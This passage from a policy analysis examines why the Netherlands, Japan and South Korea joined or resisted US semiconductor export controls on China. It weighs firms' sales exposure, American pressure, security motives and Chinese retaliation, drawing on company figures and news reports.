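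The Dutch government extended its controls in 2024, when ASML sold more to China than in any earlier year, but the extension cost the company almost nothing. This weakens what looks like the strongest evidence against the exposure claim. The US government had already closed off the sales, and the extension gave the Dutch government back the power to decide on them. ASML called the change technical, because it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for the same licences, and it left its financial outlook unchanged.

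The 2025 extension also cost ASML little. Measuring and inspection tools of all kinds made up 3 per cent of its worldwide system sales in 2024, and the company expected no additional effect on its business.

The first DUV rule is harder to explain in this way, because in early 2023 American law did not yet stop ASML from selling immersion machines to China. Under the usual American rule, Washington could control a foreign machine bound for China only if American parts made up more than 25 per cent of its value, and ASML's machines contained less. But Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule to control machines with any American content at all. Many observers believe that the threat of this rule persuaded the Dutch to adopt controls, though neither government has said so. If the Dutch expected Washington to block the sales anyway, ASML's exposure to China hardly mattered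 to their decision.

In December 2022 Washington also placed Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the leading Chinese maker of lithography machines, on its Entity List, which CSIS thinks probably helped to win Dutch and Japanese support. The listing made it harder for the company to buy foreign lasers and mirrors, which protected ASML from a future competitor. The Chinese firm was then more than 15 years behind, so ASML was in no danger of losing the Chinese market to local rivals soon. This rules out another version of the exposure claim, that the Dutch gave up sales they expected to lose anyway.

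Washington also wanted ASML to stop servicing machines it had already sold to China, which could shut down some factories within weeks or months. The Dutch government resisted and kept the right to decide on servicing case by case, while ASML's service revenue from China was growing. ASML does not publish this revenue by country, but subtracting its system sales to China from its total sales there gives roughly €0.9 billion in 2023 and €1.4 billion in 2025. These estimates have a margin of error of about €0.1 billion because the published shares used to calculate them are rounded.

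### The security argument

Ministers said they acted for security reasons. Schreinemacher wrote in her letter that the controls were meant to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, avoid unwanted long-term dependence on other countries, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The letter did not mention China or ASML. Klever said in 2024 that she had decided "for reasons of security", because technical advances had made exports of such machines riskier.

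These statements are weak evidence of motive. EU law lets a member state control goods that are not on the common list only on limited grounds, chiefly public security, so a minister acting purely to please Washington would have had to write much the same letter. According to CSIS, EU law also influenced how the United States justified its October 2022 rules. Washington emphasized the link between advanced chips and China's nuclear weapons partly to remind the Dutch that EU law allowed them to act on such grounds without a vote in parliament, where the coalition had a thin majority.

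The concern had some basis, however. In February 2023 ASML disclosed in its 2022 annual report that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology and that this might have broken export control rules, though it did not consider the loss material. Preserving technological leadership is as much a commercial aim as a military one, and it gives a government a reason to refuse sales that help a competitor learn.

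ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued in September 2024 that it was becoming harder to present the restrictions as a national security measure and that their motive looked increasingly economic. ASML had 36 per cent of its sales in China, so it had an obvious interest in that view. But the timing gives his argument some support, because Dutch worries about China's armed forces developed gradually, while the controls came in steps that followed Washington's. Security concerns can explain why the Dutch found the American requests acceptable, but American pressure explains much better why they agreed when they did.

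### The four predictions

ASML's sales to China doubled in euros between 2019 and 2022, before the Dutch joined the controls, but their share of its total sales fell from 17 to 14 per cent between 2020 and 2022. The share fell only because ASML grew even faster elsewhere, and the backlog of unfilled Chinese orders was large. The strict version of the exposure claim therefore fails for DUV machines unless one measures exposure by share alone. It cannot be tested for EUV machines, because ASML had no EUV sales to China to lose.

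The Dutch case fits less well with the prediction that states stay out of controls when their trade with the target is steady or rising. The Netherlands joined in 2023, when ASML's sales to China were rising, and extended its controls in 2024, when those sales were at a record high. The extension is weak evidence against the prediction because American rules had already stopped most of the sales it covered. The 2023 rule is stronger evidence because the government chose to restrict machines that ASML could still legally sell and that customers were waiting for, although a long queue of other buyers reduced the loss.

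The Dutch case alone cannot show whether countries whose trade with the target falls faster join controls earlier. Japan, whose matching rule took effect in July 2023, is not an independent second case, because it joined through the same talks on a timetable that Washington had started. The Dutch record shows no sign of the predicted link over time. The government tightened its rules in 2019 and 2025, when ASML's sales to China fell, and also in 2023 and 2024, when they rose sharply.

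The Dutch record, like CoCom's, fits well with the prediction that members resist extending controls to goods they still sell in volume. The government left KrF and other older machines uncontrolled, added immersion models only after Washington had restricted them, and would not ban servicing. In January 2026 ASML expected China to fall to about 20 per cent of its total sales that year, which it forecast at €34 billion to €39 billion. Sales to China would then be €6.8 billion to €7.8 billion, 18 to 29 per cent less than in 2025 but still more than twice the 2022 level. If shrinking trade makes governments more willing to join controls, Dutch resistance should have weakened in 2026, when the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, proposed much more extensive controls.

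## Japan: chipmaking tools and a growing Chinese market

Japan joined the controls through the same talks as the Netherlands. Unlike the Dutch firm ASML, Japan's largest toolmaker, Tokyo Electron, has American rivals in its main business, so it stood to gain customers when Washington barred those rivals from parts of the Chinese market. By joining, Japan gave up those potential sales as well as some existing ones.

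### The 2023 rule

Yasutoshi Nishimura, then head of Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), announced the rule on 31 March 2023, two months after the three-country understanding. The ministry issued it on 23 May and it took effect on 23 July, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. Exporters need a licence to send 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to any country. The International Energy Agency's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists 11 kinds for depositing thin layers, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection.

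When a reporter asked whether he had China in mind, Nishimura said he had no particular country in mind and that Japan was not following the American measure of October 2022, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). Minutes earlier he had announced a ban on exporting certain industrial goods to Russia, so Japan was willing to name a target in other cases.

The rule still treats destinations differently. Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang (2023) explain in *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that exporters to trusted countries such as the United States can get one licence for many shipments. Exporters to China need a separate licence for each shipment, unless METI grants them a special one for repeat sales to an established customer. Nishimura called the rule "not an export ban but a control" and said that METI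 would permit exports as usual where it saw no risk of military use. Like a Wassenaar listing, the rule left the government free to approve sales.

Joining was also legally easy. METI raised the number of controlled equipment categories from 10 to 33 by amending a ministerial order and did not have to change the underlying act.

### How the list compares with the American and Dutch ones

The American rules of October 2022 listed only 11 types of advanced tool, but they restricted more trade than the Japanese list. They named China and set a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies. They also stopped American firms from selling ordinary tools to factories that make advanced chips. Japan had no such ban. CSIS found that Japan's controls on buyers and uses dealt with weapons of mass destruction, so a Japanese firm could generally still sell an unlisted etching machine to an advanced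 Chinese factory.

In lithography, however, Japan's rule was stricter than the first Dutch one. It covers machines that use light of 193 nanometres or more if

0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture ≤ 45.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. In air it cannot exceed 1, so a dry machine has a score of at least 48 and the rule does not cover it. The best immersion machines have an aperture of 1.35 and a score of 36, so they need a licence. The Wassenaar formula uses 0.35 in place of 0.25, which gives the same machines a score of 50, so it does not restrict them.

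ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i also have an aperture of 1.35. Japan's formula would have covered them from the start, while the Dutch government added them only in September 2024. A strict rule on immersion machines cost Japan less than it would have cost the Netherlands, because Nikon, Japan's only maker of them, sells far fewer than ASML.

### Sales to China before and after the rule

China bought around 30 per cent of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment when Nishimura announced the rule, according to the reporter who questioned him. According to CSIS, China accounted for around half of Japan's equipment sales in the first three quarters of 2024. Tokyo Electron's figures, for financial years running from April to March, show a similar change. The amounts are in billions of yen.

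| Year to March | Total sales | Sales to China | China's share | Sales elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,209 | 527 | 24% | 1,682 |
| 2024 | 1,831 | 813 | 44% | 1,017 |
| 2025 | 2,432 | 1,015 | 42% | 1,417 |

The figures for the first two years come from Tokyo Electron's annual securities report (*有価証券報告書*), and those for the third from the one filed a year later.

Japan's exposure to China had probably not fallen before it joined the export controls in 2023. Five leading Japanese toolmakers' combined sales to China fell for the first time in the year to March 2026, according to figures from the newspaper Nikkei in TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026).

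It is harder to tell whether Tokyo Electron's own sales to China fell. Its total sales were ¥1,127 billion in the year to March 2020, according to its *有価証券報告書* (2022), and almost doubled over the next three years. Its sales to China could have fallen over that period only if China had accounted for more than 47 per cent of the total at the start, a higher share than in any year in the table. But total sales grew by only 10 per cent in the last year before the rule, so sales to China may have dipped slightly that year.

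The big increase in sales to China came after Japan had joined. Tokyo Electron's sales there rose by 54 per cent in the year to March 2024, while its sales elsewhere fell by 40 per cent. The Washington Times (2023), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Chinese chip firms had been stockpiling Japanese supplies before the rule. Consistent with this, Tokyo Electron's balance of advance payments from customers rose from ¥103 billion to ¥289 billion in the year to March 2023. The company does not break these payments down by country, so some of the increase may have come from buyers elsewhere.

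Japan also had more to lose from further controls over the years. If Tokyo Electron's sales to China earned its average net profit margin, they brought in about ¥113 billion in profit in the year to March 2023 and about ¥227 billion in the year to March 2025.

The decline came in 2025, when China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales fell from about 43 to 34 per cent in the first quarter. According to the *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, the company had shipped some orders early, and investment by newer Chinese customers had passed its peak. In the year to March 2026, the five toolmakers' combined sales to China fell to ¥1.47 trillion, a drop of 10 or 12 per cent (TrendForce gives both figures). Combined Chinese sales at Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai, which make tools for forming circuits on wafers, fell by nearly 20 per cent. Sales of tools for testing and packaging chips held up better.

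Total sales of chipmaking equipment in China barely changed, from $49.6 billion in 2024 to $49.3 billion in 2025, according to Japan's equipment makers' association, SEAJ (2026), so weak Chinese demand does not explain the drop. TrendForce attributes the Japanese losses to Chinese competitors such as Naura. Chinese chipmakers must now buy more than half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers. Export controls may also account for some of the loss.

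Japanese firms were therefore losing the Chinese market as the exposure claim describes, but two to three years after Japan had joined the controls. Tokyo Electron's finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, expected growing sales of tools for advanced chips to offset the loss, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025). If so, further controls would cost Japan less than they would have in 2024. They would also be less effective where Chinese firms can now make the same tools.

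### What Japan gave up in 2023

Tokyo Electron's growth in China after July 2023 means either that the listed tools were a small part of its business there or that METI licensed many of them. The company's sales figures fit both explanations, but the list suggests the first is at least partly right.

Five of the 23 categories concern only EUV lithography, such as equipment for inspecting EUV masks. Chinese chipmakers, who have no EUV machines, had little use for this equipment. Another category covers tools that etch silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon, a step in making the newest type of transistor. About ten Japanese companies needed licences, according to *Japan restricts chipmaking equipment exports as US seeks to contain China*, a Bloomberg story in the South China Morning Post. Nishimura expected a limited overall effect on Japanese firms.

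American controls may also have reduced demand for the listed tools before Japan restricted them. CSIS notes that nearly every Chinese chip factory depends on American equipment. A Chinese firm that could not buy American tools for an advanced production line had less reason to buy Japanese ones for the same line. Sales of the listed tools could therefore have shrunk before Japan joined, as the exposure claim predicts, but because of the American controls.

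But Japanese firms also gave up a commercial opportunity. CSIS argued that Japanese firms had avoided competing in some American-dominated products because the research would cost billions of dollars and win them little market share. With American firms shut out, a near-monopoly in China could have made that investment worthwhile, and the new products might later have taken sales from American firms elsewhere. Japan's past sales do not reflect this loss, which might have been larger than the loss of current orders.

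### Later requests from Washington

In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials were urging Japan to go further and limit sales to China of specialised chemicals such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern. Japan wanted to assess the existing controls first. It had the legal means, because in 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, it had begun to require individual licences for photoresist and two other chip chemicals sold to that country. Its reluctance over China more likely came from concern about sales or retaliation.

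Japan's handling of servicing is weaker evidence that it was protecting its sales. Nakagawa and colleagues point out that the 2023 rule requires a licence for technology needed to use the listed tools. But CSIS says Japan's wider power to control services covers only weapons of mass destruction, so the government had little legal basis for stopping repairs to unlisted machines. Still, a lot of money was at stake. Spare parts, servicing, upgrades and used machines brought Tokyo Electron ¥538 billion worldwide in the year to March 2025, more than a fifth of its sales.

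Japan was more willing to add advanced products. In September 2024 it restricted scanning electron microscopes and technology for making the newest type of transistor. On 17 January 2025 METI proposed controls on 21 more items. The proposal covered testing and measuring equipment, design software, materials and chips, according to CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025).

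The proposal came two days after the Dutch extension and about six weeks after the American package of December 2024, which had exempted Japan and the Netherlands from its extraterritorial controls. Bloomberg had reported in July 2024 that Washington was warning allies it might use such controls against Tokyo Electron and ASML. That October, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on China wrote to Japan's ambassador to demand urgent action.

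This pressure fits the timing of Japan's extension much better than sales do, since Tokyo Electron was selling more in China at the time than in either of the two previous years. But Japan added mostly advanced products to its list and left most tools for older chips uncontrolled.

### Security, the alliance and Japan's own chip industry

Japan has clearer security reasons than the Netherlands to deny China technology. Rogowsky stresses Japan's proximity to China and its worry about the Chinese military build-up. In December 2022, a month before the understanding, Japan adopted a National Security Strategy that called for stronger export controls. Nishimura justified the 2023 rule by citing an "increasingly severe" security environment. But Japan had faced that danger for years without restricting these tools, and it acted only after months of American lobbying.

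Japan's alliance with the United States explains the timing better. Japan relies on American protection, and the Huawei research described earlier found that such reliance is a better guide to a country's choices than its trade with China. Japan also learned from the Toshiba affair that appearing lax can have consequences. According to CSIS, the scandal led Japan to overhaul its export control law and set up a centre to support its controls. Japanese leaders have continued to coordinate with Washington, and in a joint statement in February 2025 the two governments promised further talks on aligning export controls.

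The government also wanted to rebuild chipmaking at home, which gave it a third reason to cooperate. In 2021 METI set the goal of making Japan "strategically essential and strategically independent" as the United States and China competed. Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 with government backing to make 2-nanometre chips, agreed in December 2022 to develop them with the American firm IBM. Access to American technology may have been compensation for joining the controls, but neither government has described it that way.

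New Japanese factories have so far bought far too few tools to make up for those that China did not get. Tokyo Electron's sales in Japan fell from ¥240 billion in the year to March 2023 to ¥190 billion two years later. In 2025 chipmakers in Japan bought $9.5 billion of equipment from all suppliers, less than a fifth of what those in China bought.

All of these reasons made Japan more likely to join, so it is unclear from the decision alone which mattered most. But Japan's case shows that a government can accept a growing commercial cost if enough other reasons favour joining.

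### Minerals and the fear of retaliation

Japan had lost Chinese mineral supplies before. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near the disputed Senkaku Islands. Chinese shipments to Japan of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, then stopped for about two months. China's government denied ordering an embargo.

This history helps explain why Japan named no country in its 2023 rule. According to Rogowsky, Japan also let the United States lead publicly and preferred broad agreements, so that Japanese firms would not be the only ones at a disadvantage.

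On 3 July 2023, 20 days before Japan's rule took effect, China announced a licensing requirement for gallium and germanium exports. Like Japan's rule, it covered every destination, so China could slow shipments to Japan without openly singling it out. Japan's rule still took effect on schedule, so if China meant to change Japan's mind, it failed. In December 2024, the day after Washington announced new export controls, China banned exports of both metals to the United States but not to Japan.

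China could still use the threat to discourage further controls. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan placed more limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that it feared losing access to minerals needed for making cars. This supports Hirschman's reasoning better than the exposure claim, because Toyota sells no chipmaking tools, so toolmakers' sales alone would understate what Japan could lose. When METI proposed the 21 items in January 2025, China's commerce ministry said it reserved the right to take "necessary measures."

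China took a more severe measure against Japan over a different dispute. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is a legal condition for Japan to use its armed forces in support of an ally. On 6 January 2026 China banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to Japan's military, and to any other buyer if the goods would strengthen that military.

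Under the decision rule set out earlier, only the extra retaliation from joining should count. If China will withhold minerals because of Taiwan anyway, Japan has less to lose by tightening its chip controls. But China applied this ban to military uses and could still widen it to ordinary industry, so Japanese carmakers still have reason to urge caution.

### The four predictions and the Dutch comparison

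The first prediction, that sales of the controlled product fall before a state joins, appears to fail for Japan's toolmaking industry as a whole but might hold for particular products. The leading toolmakers' combined sales to China had apparently never fallen before 2023. Sales of the 23 listed kinds of tool may have fallen, especially after the American controls, but neither METI nor the companies publish them separately.

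Japan is stronger evidence against the prediction that countries stay out of export controls when their trade exposure to the target is steady or rising. It joined the controls when China was buying around 30 per cent of its chipmaking equipment exports, and proposed more when the share was about half. The Dutch case is also evidence against the prediction, though in both countries the 2024 and 2025 controls did not restrict most sales of older equipment.

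The order in which Japan and the Netherlands joined is almost no evidence of whether shrinking trade with China predicts timing. Japan's rule took effect 40 days before the Dutch one, although China made up 24 per cent of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2023 and only 14 per cent of ASML's in 2022. Both countries had agreed in the same talks to act, so the gap probably reflects how long each took to draft its rule.

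Japan resists controls on goods that its firms still sell to China in large quantities, which fits the fourth prediction. It was slow to act on chemicals, and it left most tools for making older chips off its control list. But lost sales were not its only reason for caution. Threats of retaliation grew in the same period, and tools for older chips matter less for advanced weapons and AI.

The Japanese and Dutch records are alike in most respects. Both governments joined after American pressure, both countries' leading toolmakers then sold far more to China, and both governments extended their controls soon after Washington extended its own. The biggest difference is that ASML's Chinese sales dipped only a little in 2025, while Japan's makers of wafer-processing tools lost nearly a fifth of theirs in the year to March 2026, at least partly to Chinese competitors. If shrinking trade makes governments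 more willing to restrict it, Japan should have become more willing than the Netherlands to accept new controls in 2026.

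## South Korea: memory chips, factories in China and partial alignment

South Korea took no part in the January 2023 understanding, and it had no equivalent of the Dutch and Japanese rules on chipmaking tools when CSIS surveyed allied controls two years later. Korean firms still stopped some sales to China, partly because American law forced them to and partly by choice. Since the end of 2024, the Korean government has also been adding to its own control list. Only the government's list counts as joining, and counting the halted sales as well would make Korea look like much stronger evidence for the exposure claim than it is.

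### Chips sold to China and chips made there

Korean firms make two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on, and high-bandwidth memory is stacked DRAM. NAND flash, used in phones and storage drives, keeps data when the power is off. Fortune (2024), citing the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy, reported that South Korea had the biggest share of China's memory market and ranked second, after Japan, as a supplier of silicon wafers and of chipmaking materials and parts.

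The two big Korean memory firms also make much of their output in China. SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi produces about 40 per cent of its DRAM, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea’s Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout*. The company also has a NAND plant in Dalian. The same article says Samsung's factories in Xi'an make 35 per cent of the world's NAND, but the figure is probably a share of Samsung's own output. The two firms together account for 51 per cent of world NAND sales, according to an American trade notice reported in Lee (2026), *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*. That total includes a good part from SK Hynix, and Samsung makes NAND in Korea too, so Xi'an is unlikely to make 35 per cent of the world's supply.

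Korea's export statistics exclude the output of these factories. When SK Hynix makes a chip in Wuxi and sells it to a Chinese phone company, the chip never crosses the Korean border. Exports to China can therefore collapse without reducing the firm's dependence on China. Suppose a company makes 60 units of DRAM in Korea and 40 in Wuxi, and it redirects all its Korean output from Chinese to American buyers. Its exports from Korea to China fall to zero, but 40 per cent of its output still comes from a plant that needs Chinese permits, power and staff. If the company then adds 30 units of capacity in Korea, the Chinese plant's share drops to 31 per cent, but the company would still lose the same factory if Beijing acted against it.

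The firms seem to be doing something like this. Ryu Young-ho, an analyst at NH Investment & Securities, said in 2025 that both firms had planned their new lines mainly in Korea while keeping their operations in China as they were, according to Daily Sabah's *Samsung, SK Hynix shares fall as US makes China production harder*.

### The shift towards American buyers

In November 2026 the Bank of Korea published an analysis of where South Korea's AI-related exports go. *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens* (Im, 2026) gives the shares for China, Taiwan and the United States, and the last row of the table is the remainder.

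| Destination | 2023 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 33.3% | 26.8% |
| Taiwan | 8.0% | 14.8% |
| United States | 9.8% | 15.8% |
| Everywhere else | 48.9% | 42.6% |

China's share fell by 6.5 points, but the share of "everywhere else" fell by almost as much, so this looks more like very fast growth in sales to two places than a retreat from China. The bank's figures are shares, but sales to China rose in dollars if total AI-related exports grew by more than 24 per cent between the two periods. Exports very probably grew that much, since 2023 was a slump year for memory makers and AI companies have been buying heavily since. Korea's exposure to China can then shrink as a share while growing in value, as ASML's did in 2025.

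The bank mainly argued that even these shares are misleading. Much of the high-bandwidth memory that Korea ships to Taiwan ends up in the United States, because firms in Taiwan combine it with processors for American customers. Over the past year, 50 per cent of the memory exports from SK Hynix's two Korean sites went to Taiwan and 41 per cent to China and Hong Kong, leaving 9 per cent for the rest of the world. Yet the United States accounted for 69 per cent of SK Hynix's revenue last year. The bank concluded that Korea's AI industry increasingly depends on spending by American technology companies, even if its export destinations look varied.

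Based on the same figures, Korea's sales to Chinese buyers may be smaller than its exports to China. If American customers provide 69 per cent of SK Hynix's revenue, all other customers provide 31 per cent, which is less than the 41 per cent of exports that go to China and Hong Kong. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because revenue includes chips made in China, but some of the memory shipped to China is probably for American companies that have their products assembled there.

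Under the decision rule set out earlier, this shift affects two terms. It lowers the profit that Korean firms would lose by giving up Chinese customers, as the exposure claim requires. It also gives Seoul much more to fear from American displeasure, because the country's largest memory maker earns two-thirds of its revenue from American customers. If Seoul then adopts controls, the export figures alone are not enough to tell which of the two effects led it to do so.

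### American rules and the factory waivers

The American controls of October 2022 covered tools that Samsung and SK Hynix needed for their Chinese plants. Kim (2022) reported in *Samsung, SK on alert over US export ban on chip equipment* that the companies were on high alert, but that the Korean government expected no immediate effect because non-Chinese companies could still get permits.

Washington later made this easier by granting the two firms "validated end-user" status, which let them ship certain American tools to approved sites in China under one general authorisation, without a licence for each shipment. An industry official told The Korea Times (2025) that the status had reduced uncertainty for the companies. The Korean government had not adopted matching controls in return, so Korean firms benefited from the waivers without their country joining the controls, though Washington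 could later withdraw the waivers.

In early 2024 American officials pressed Seoul to join the export controls. The trade minister, Cheong Inkyo, said Korea was reviewing controls on chipmaking equipment and similar goods through a multinational framework and any curbs would take months, according to Fortune. This route suited a government in no hurry, especially because Russia could veto additions to the Wassenaar lists.

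The American rules of 2 December 2024 brought Korean chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory under extraterritorial control, including memory that Korean firms sold directly from Korea. The Commerce Department also added two Korea-based companies, ACM Research Korea and Empyrean Korea, to its Entity List (The Korea Times, 2024). CSIS noted that Korea might be exempted if it adopted equivalent controls.

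Korean toolmakers responded by asking their government to take a more active part. They also hoped for larger tax credits and quick passage of a law to support the chip industry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'US Export Control Emergency' Semiconductor Equipment Industry, "Government Please Take Active Role"*. In effect, they wanted some compensation from Seoul.

### The end of the waivers

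On 29 August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the waivers. Outlook Business reported that the change would take effect in 120 days. After that, the department would license what the companies needed to keep their existing plants running, but not to upgrade or expand them.

Without upgrades, the plants would slowly lose value. They already made chips a generation or two behind those from the most advanced lines in Korea. An industry source told Asia News Network that new equipment takes months to stabilise, so uncertain approvals complicate production planning. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, expected the decision to make it harder for the Korean plants in China to keep producing more advanced chips, according to The Standard's *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips*. He warned that Chinese firms might take market share from the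 Korean ones unless Washington also acted against the Chinese memory makers YMTC and CXMT. According to the same article, Chinese toolmakers and Micron might benefit.

The Korean trade ministry replied that stable operation of the plants mattered to the global supply chain and that it would keep talking to Washington, according to Aletihad. The ministry was defending Korean firms' factories in China against the United States, a position far from joining US export controls.

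Washington soon softened its position. A week after the announcement, it was reportedly considering annual approvals in place of individual permits, according to Oxford Analytica's *Washington has imposed limits and restrictions on South Korean chipmakers’ exports*. By 9 January 2026 it had approved the two firms' equipment shipments for all of 2026, according to the contents page of the Center for Economic Security and Foreign Affairs' *경제안보 Review* (2026), a Korean foreign ministry publication. The plants kept running under these one-year approvals.

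### Dalian

The ban on expansion mattered most at Dalian, where SK Hynix wanted to fill empty space in its NAND plant with American tools. In November 2026 the Commerce Department was holding the licence applications without formally refusing them, according to *美 상무부, SK하이닉스 中 다롄 공장 증설용 장비 허가 보류…뉴욕 투자에도 영향* (이, 2026), a Korean newspaper report that drew on Reuters. American officials worried that the tools would add capacity in China or help upgrade the plant, according to *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026), an opinion article.

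SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, had planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, using extra revenue the company expected from Dalian to help pay for them. By early December Washington had still not granted the licences, and Solidigm had dropped the plan. Because of its own export controls, the United States lost an investment that its government wanted.

Washington was also threatening tariffs at the time. The US Trade Representative, citing excess manufacturing capacity, proposed considering extra duties of up to 25 per cent on Korean products. President Trump warned that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300 per cent, depending on the industry. Neither threat concerned Korean export rules. A lead state can use tariff threats to win investment or to win a partner for its controls, and in late 2026 the public threats against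 Korea were about investment.

China also tried to use the dispute. The state-run *Global Times* urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure and argued that Washington was leaving South Korea to bear much of the cost. Beijing has good reason to encourage Korean firms to stay, since their plants benefit Chinese workers and customers. While it wants them there, it is unlikely to seize or close the plants, though it could still make them difficult to run.

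Since 19 November 2026, another American rule has required contract chipmakers that use American technology to get a licence before they supply advanced chips to Chinese customers. Samsung and its Taiwanese rival TSMC told Chinese customers that they would stop some shipments until licences arrived, according to *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026). The *Financial Times* named Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance as Samsung's customers, but nobody has confirmed how many chips Samsung is holding back.

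The rule also narrowed a fast track that let approved packaging companies certify a chip as exempt. Washington wanted to stop Chinese firms from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes fears that the change would hurt Samsung's contract chipmaking business and Korean packaging firms, which had used the fast track to handle orders from chip designers in third countries. Samsung changed its shipments within days of the rule, without any new Korean law.

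### What the companies chose to do

Some of the Korean retreat from China went further than the law required. In July 2026 Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly speeding up efforts to reduce their supply chains' dependence on China and gradually replacing Chinese-made tools with Korean, American and other alternatives. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*, describes this as preparation for tighter American controls. These changes concerned what the firms bought from China and do not show whether they wanted to stop selling there.

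A different threat might have pushed the two firms toward Chinese suppliers. When Washington announced the end of the waivers in 2025, analysts suggested that the firms might work more closely with Chinese toolmakers to keep their Chinese plants stable if American machines did not arrive in time. Both responses are sensible ways to avoid a shortage of equipment. An American control can therefore push a Korean firm out of the Chinese supply chain or deeper into it, depending on which supplier the firm trusts more.

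Chinese minerals are harder to replace. The Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that makers of laser equipment, which chip factories need, were short of germanium-based parts and that the shortage was disrupting production. Chinese export controls had also restricted supplies of gallium and yttrium. China's share of Korea's exports had already been falling for some time, but this did not ease the shortage.

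### What the Korean government adopted

The Korean government could already restrict technology going to China, and it did so to keep Korean companies competitive, even where the technology had no direct link to weapons. CSIS cites the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, which found that Seoul had used a law on industrial secrets "on numerous occasions" to stop firms from transferring know-how to mainland China. Commercial interest led Seoul to impose these restrictions, although under the exposure claim it should discourage them. These cases do not count as joining, because the restrictions did not match American ones.

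South Korea moved closer to joining on 6 December 2024, four days after the American memory rule. The trade ministry announced controls on 21 more items, including quantum computers, ultra-low-temperature cooling systems and 3D printing, and planned to bring them into force in the first half of 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Export controls on 21 advanced technologies and items including quantum computers*, the ministry said that many countries already had similar controls. The content mostly fits the quantum controls that other countries had been adopting since 2023, although the timing suggests a reply to Washington. Korea probably gave up few sales, and the United States had rewarded countries with equivalent controls in its quantum rule of September 2024.

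The larger change for chips came in 2026. On 28 April the trade ministry held its first "trade security dialogue" with ten leading chip, AI and quantum firms and their industry associations. It briefed them on American bills about chip controls and on new Chinese supply-chain rules, and promised to coordinate with industry from the negotiating stage onwards (ETNews, 2026). Yang Ki-wook, the official in charge, said the government would put the national interest first and help exporters keep their technological lead.

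On 13 July the ministry published a proposed revision of its control list, Public Notice No. 2026-496. The ministry invited comments until 12 August and planned to apply the new list from 1 September. *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), a briefing by the Korean law firm BKL, describes two changes to the chip controls.

The first change concerns AI processors. The existing rule covered a chip only if it had a total processing performance of at least 6,000 and data links of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance measures raw computing speed, giving more weight to more precise calculations. The new rule drops the condition about links, so chipmakers can no longer avoid the controls by slowing the connections between chips.

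The ministry also added chipmaking tools, including equipment for growing thin crystal layers on silicon, some lithography machines, protective films for EUV masks, and eight kinds of deposition tool, among them tools for depositing cobalt, tungsten and ruthenium. Deposition tools are the largest group of new entries, as on Japan's 2023 list, but Korea's entries were due to take effect more than three years after Japan's.

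South Korea already controlled exports of some chips and chipmaking equipment before its July 2026 revision, which renumbers the older entries for them, including the one for AI processors. BKL does not date those entries, but their numbers are in the range that begins with 901, which the United States also used for its quantum and chip items in September 2024. Some of them may therefore be among the 21 items the Korean government announced that December.

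Oral (2026) reported on 15 September 2026, in the Turkish newspaper article *Çip ihracatında izin krizi*, that Korea's tighter controls on chip equipment were hurting manufacturers. Some licences that used to arrive within days were taking more than two months, and firms were redesigning products to stay outside the controls, which added up to 20 per cent to their costs. Applications that had waited two months by mid-September must date from mid-July or earlier, before the new list was due to apply, so Korean officials had evidently begun to license chip tools more strictly under the older entries. Firms were willing to pay for redesigns, which also suggests that the export sales in question were still worth having.

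Enforcement had also become stricter. Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026) reports that the customs service set up a trade security task force in February 2025, added investigators at the main ports that December and created a permanent division in February 2026. From January to May 2026, the service detected violations worth 770.3 billion won, including 243.0 billion won involving controlled strategic goods. The five-month total already exceeded that for all of 2025. Because more investigators find more violations, the totals do not prove that smuggling grew. They are also not broken down by destination.

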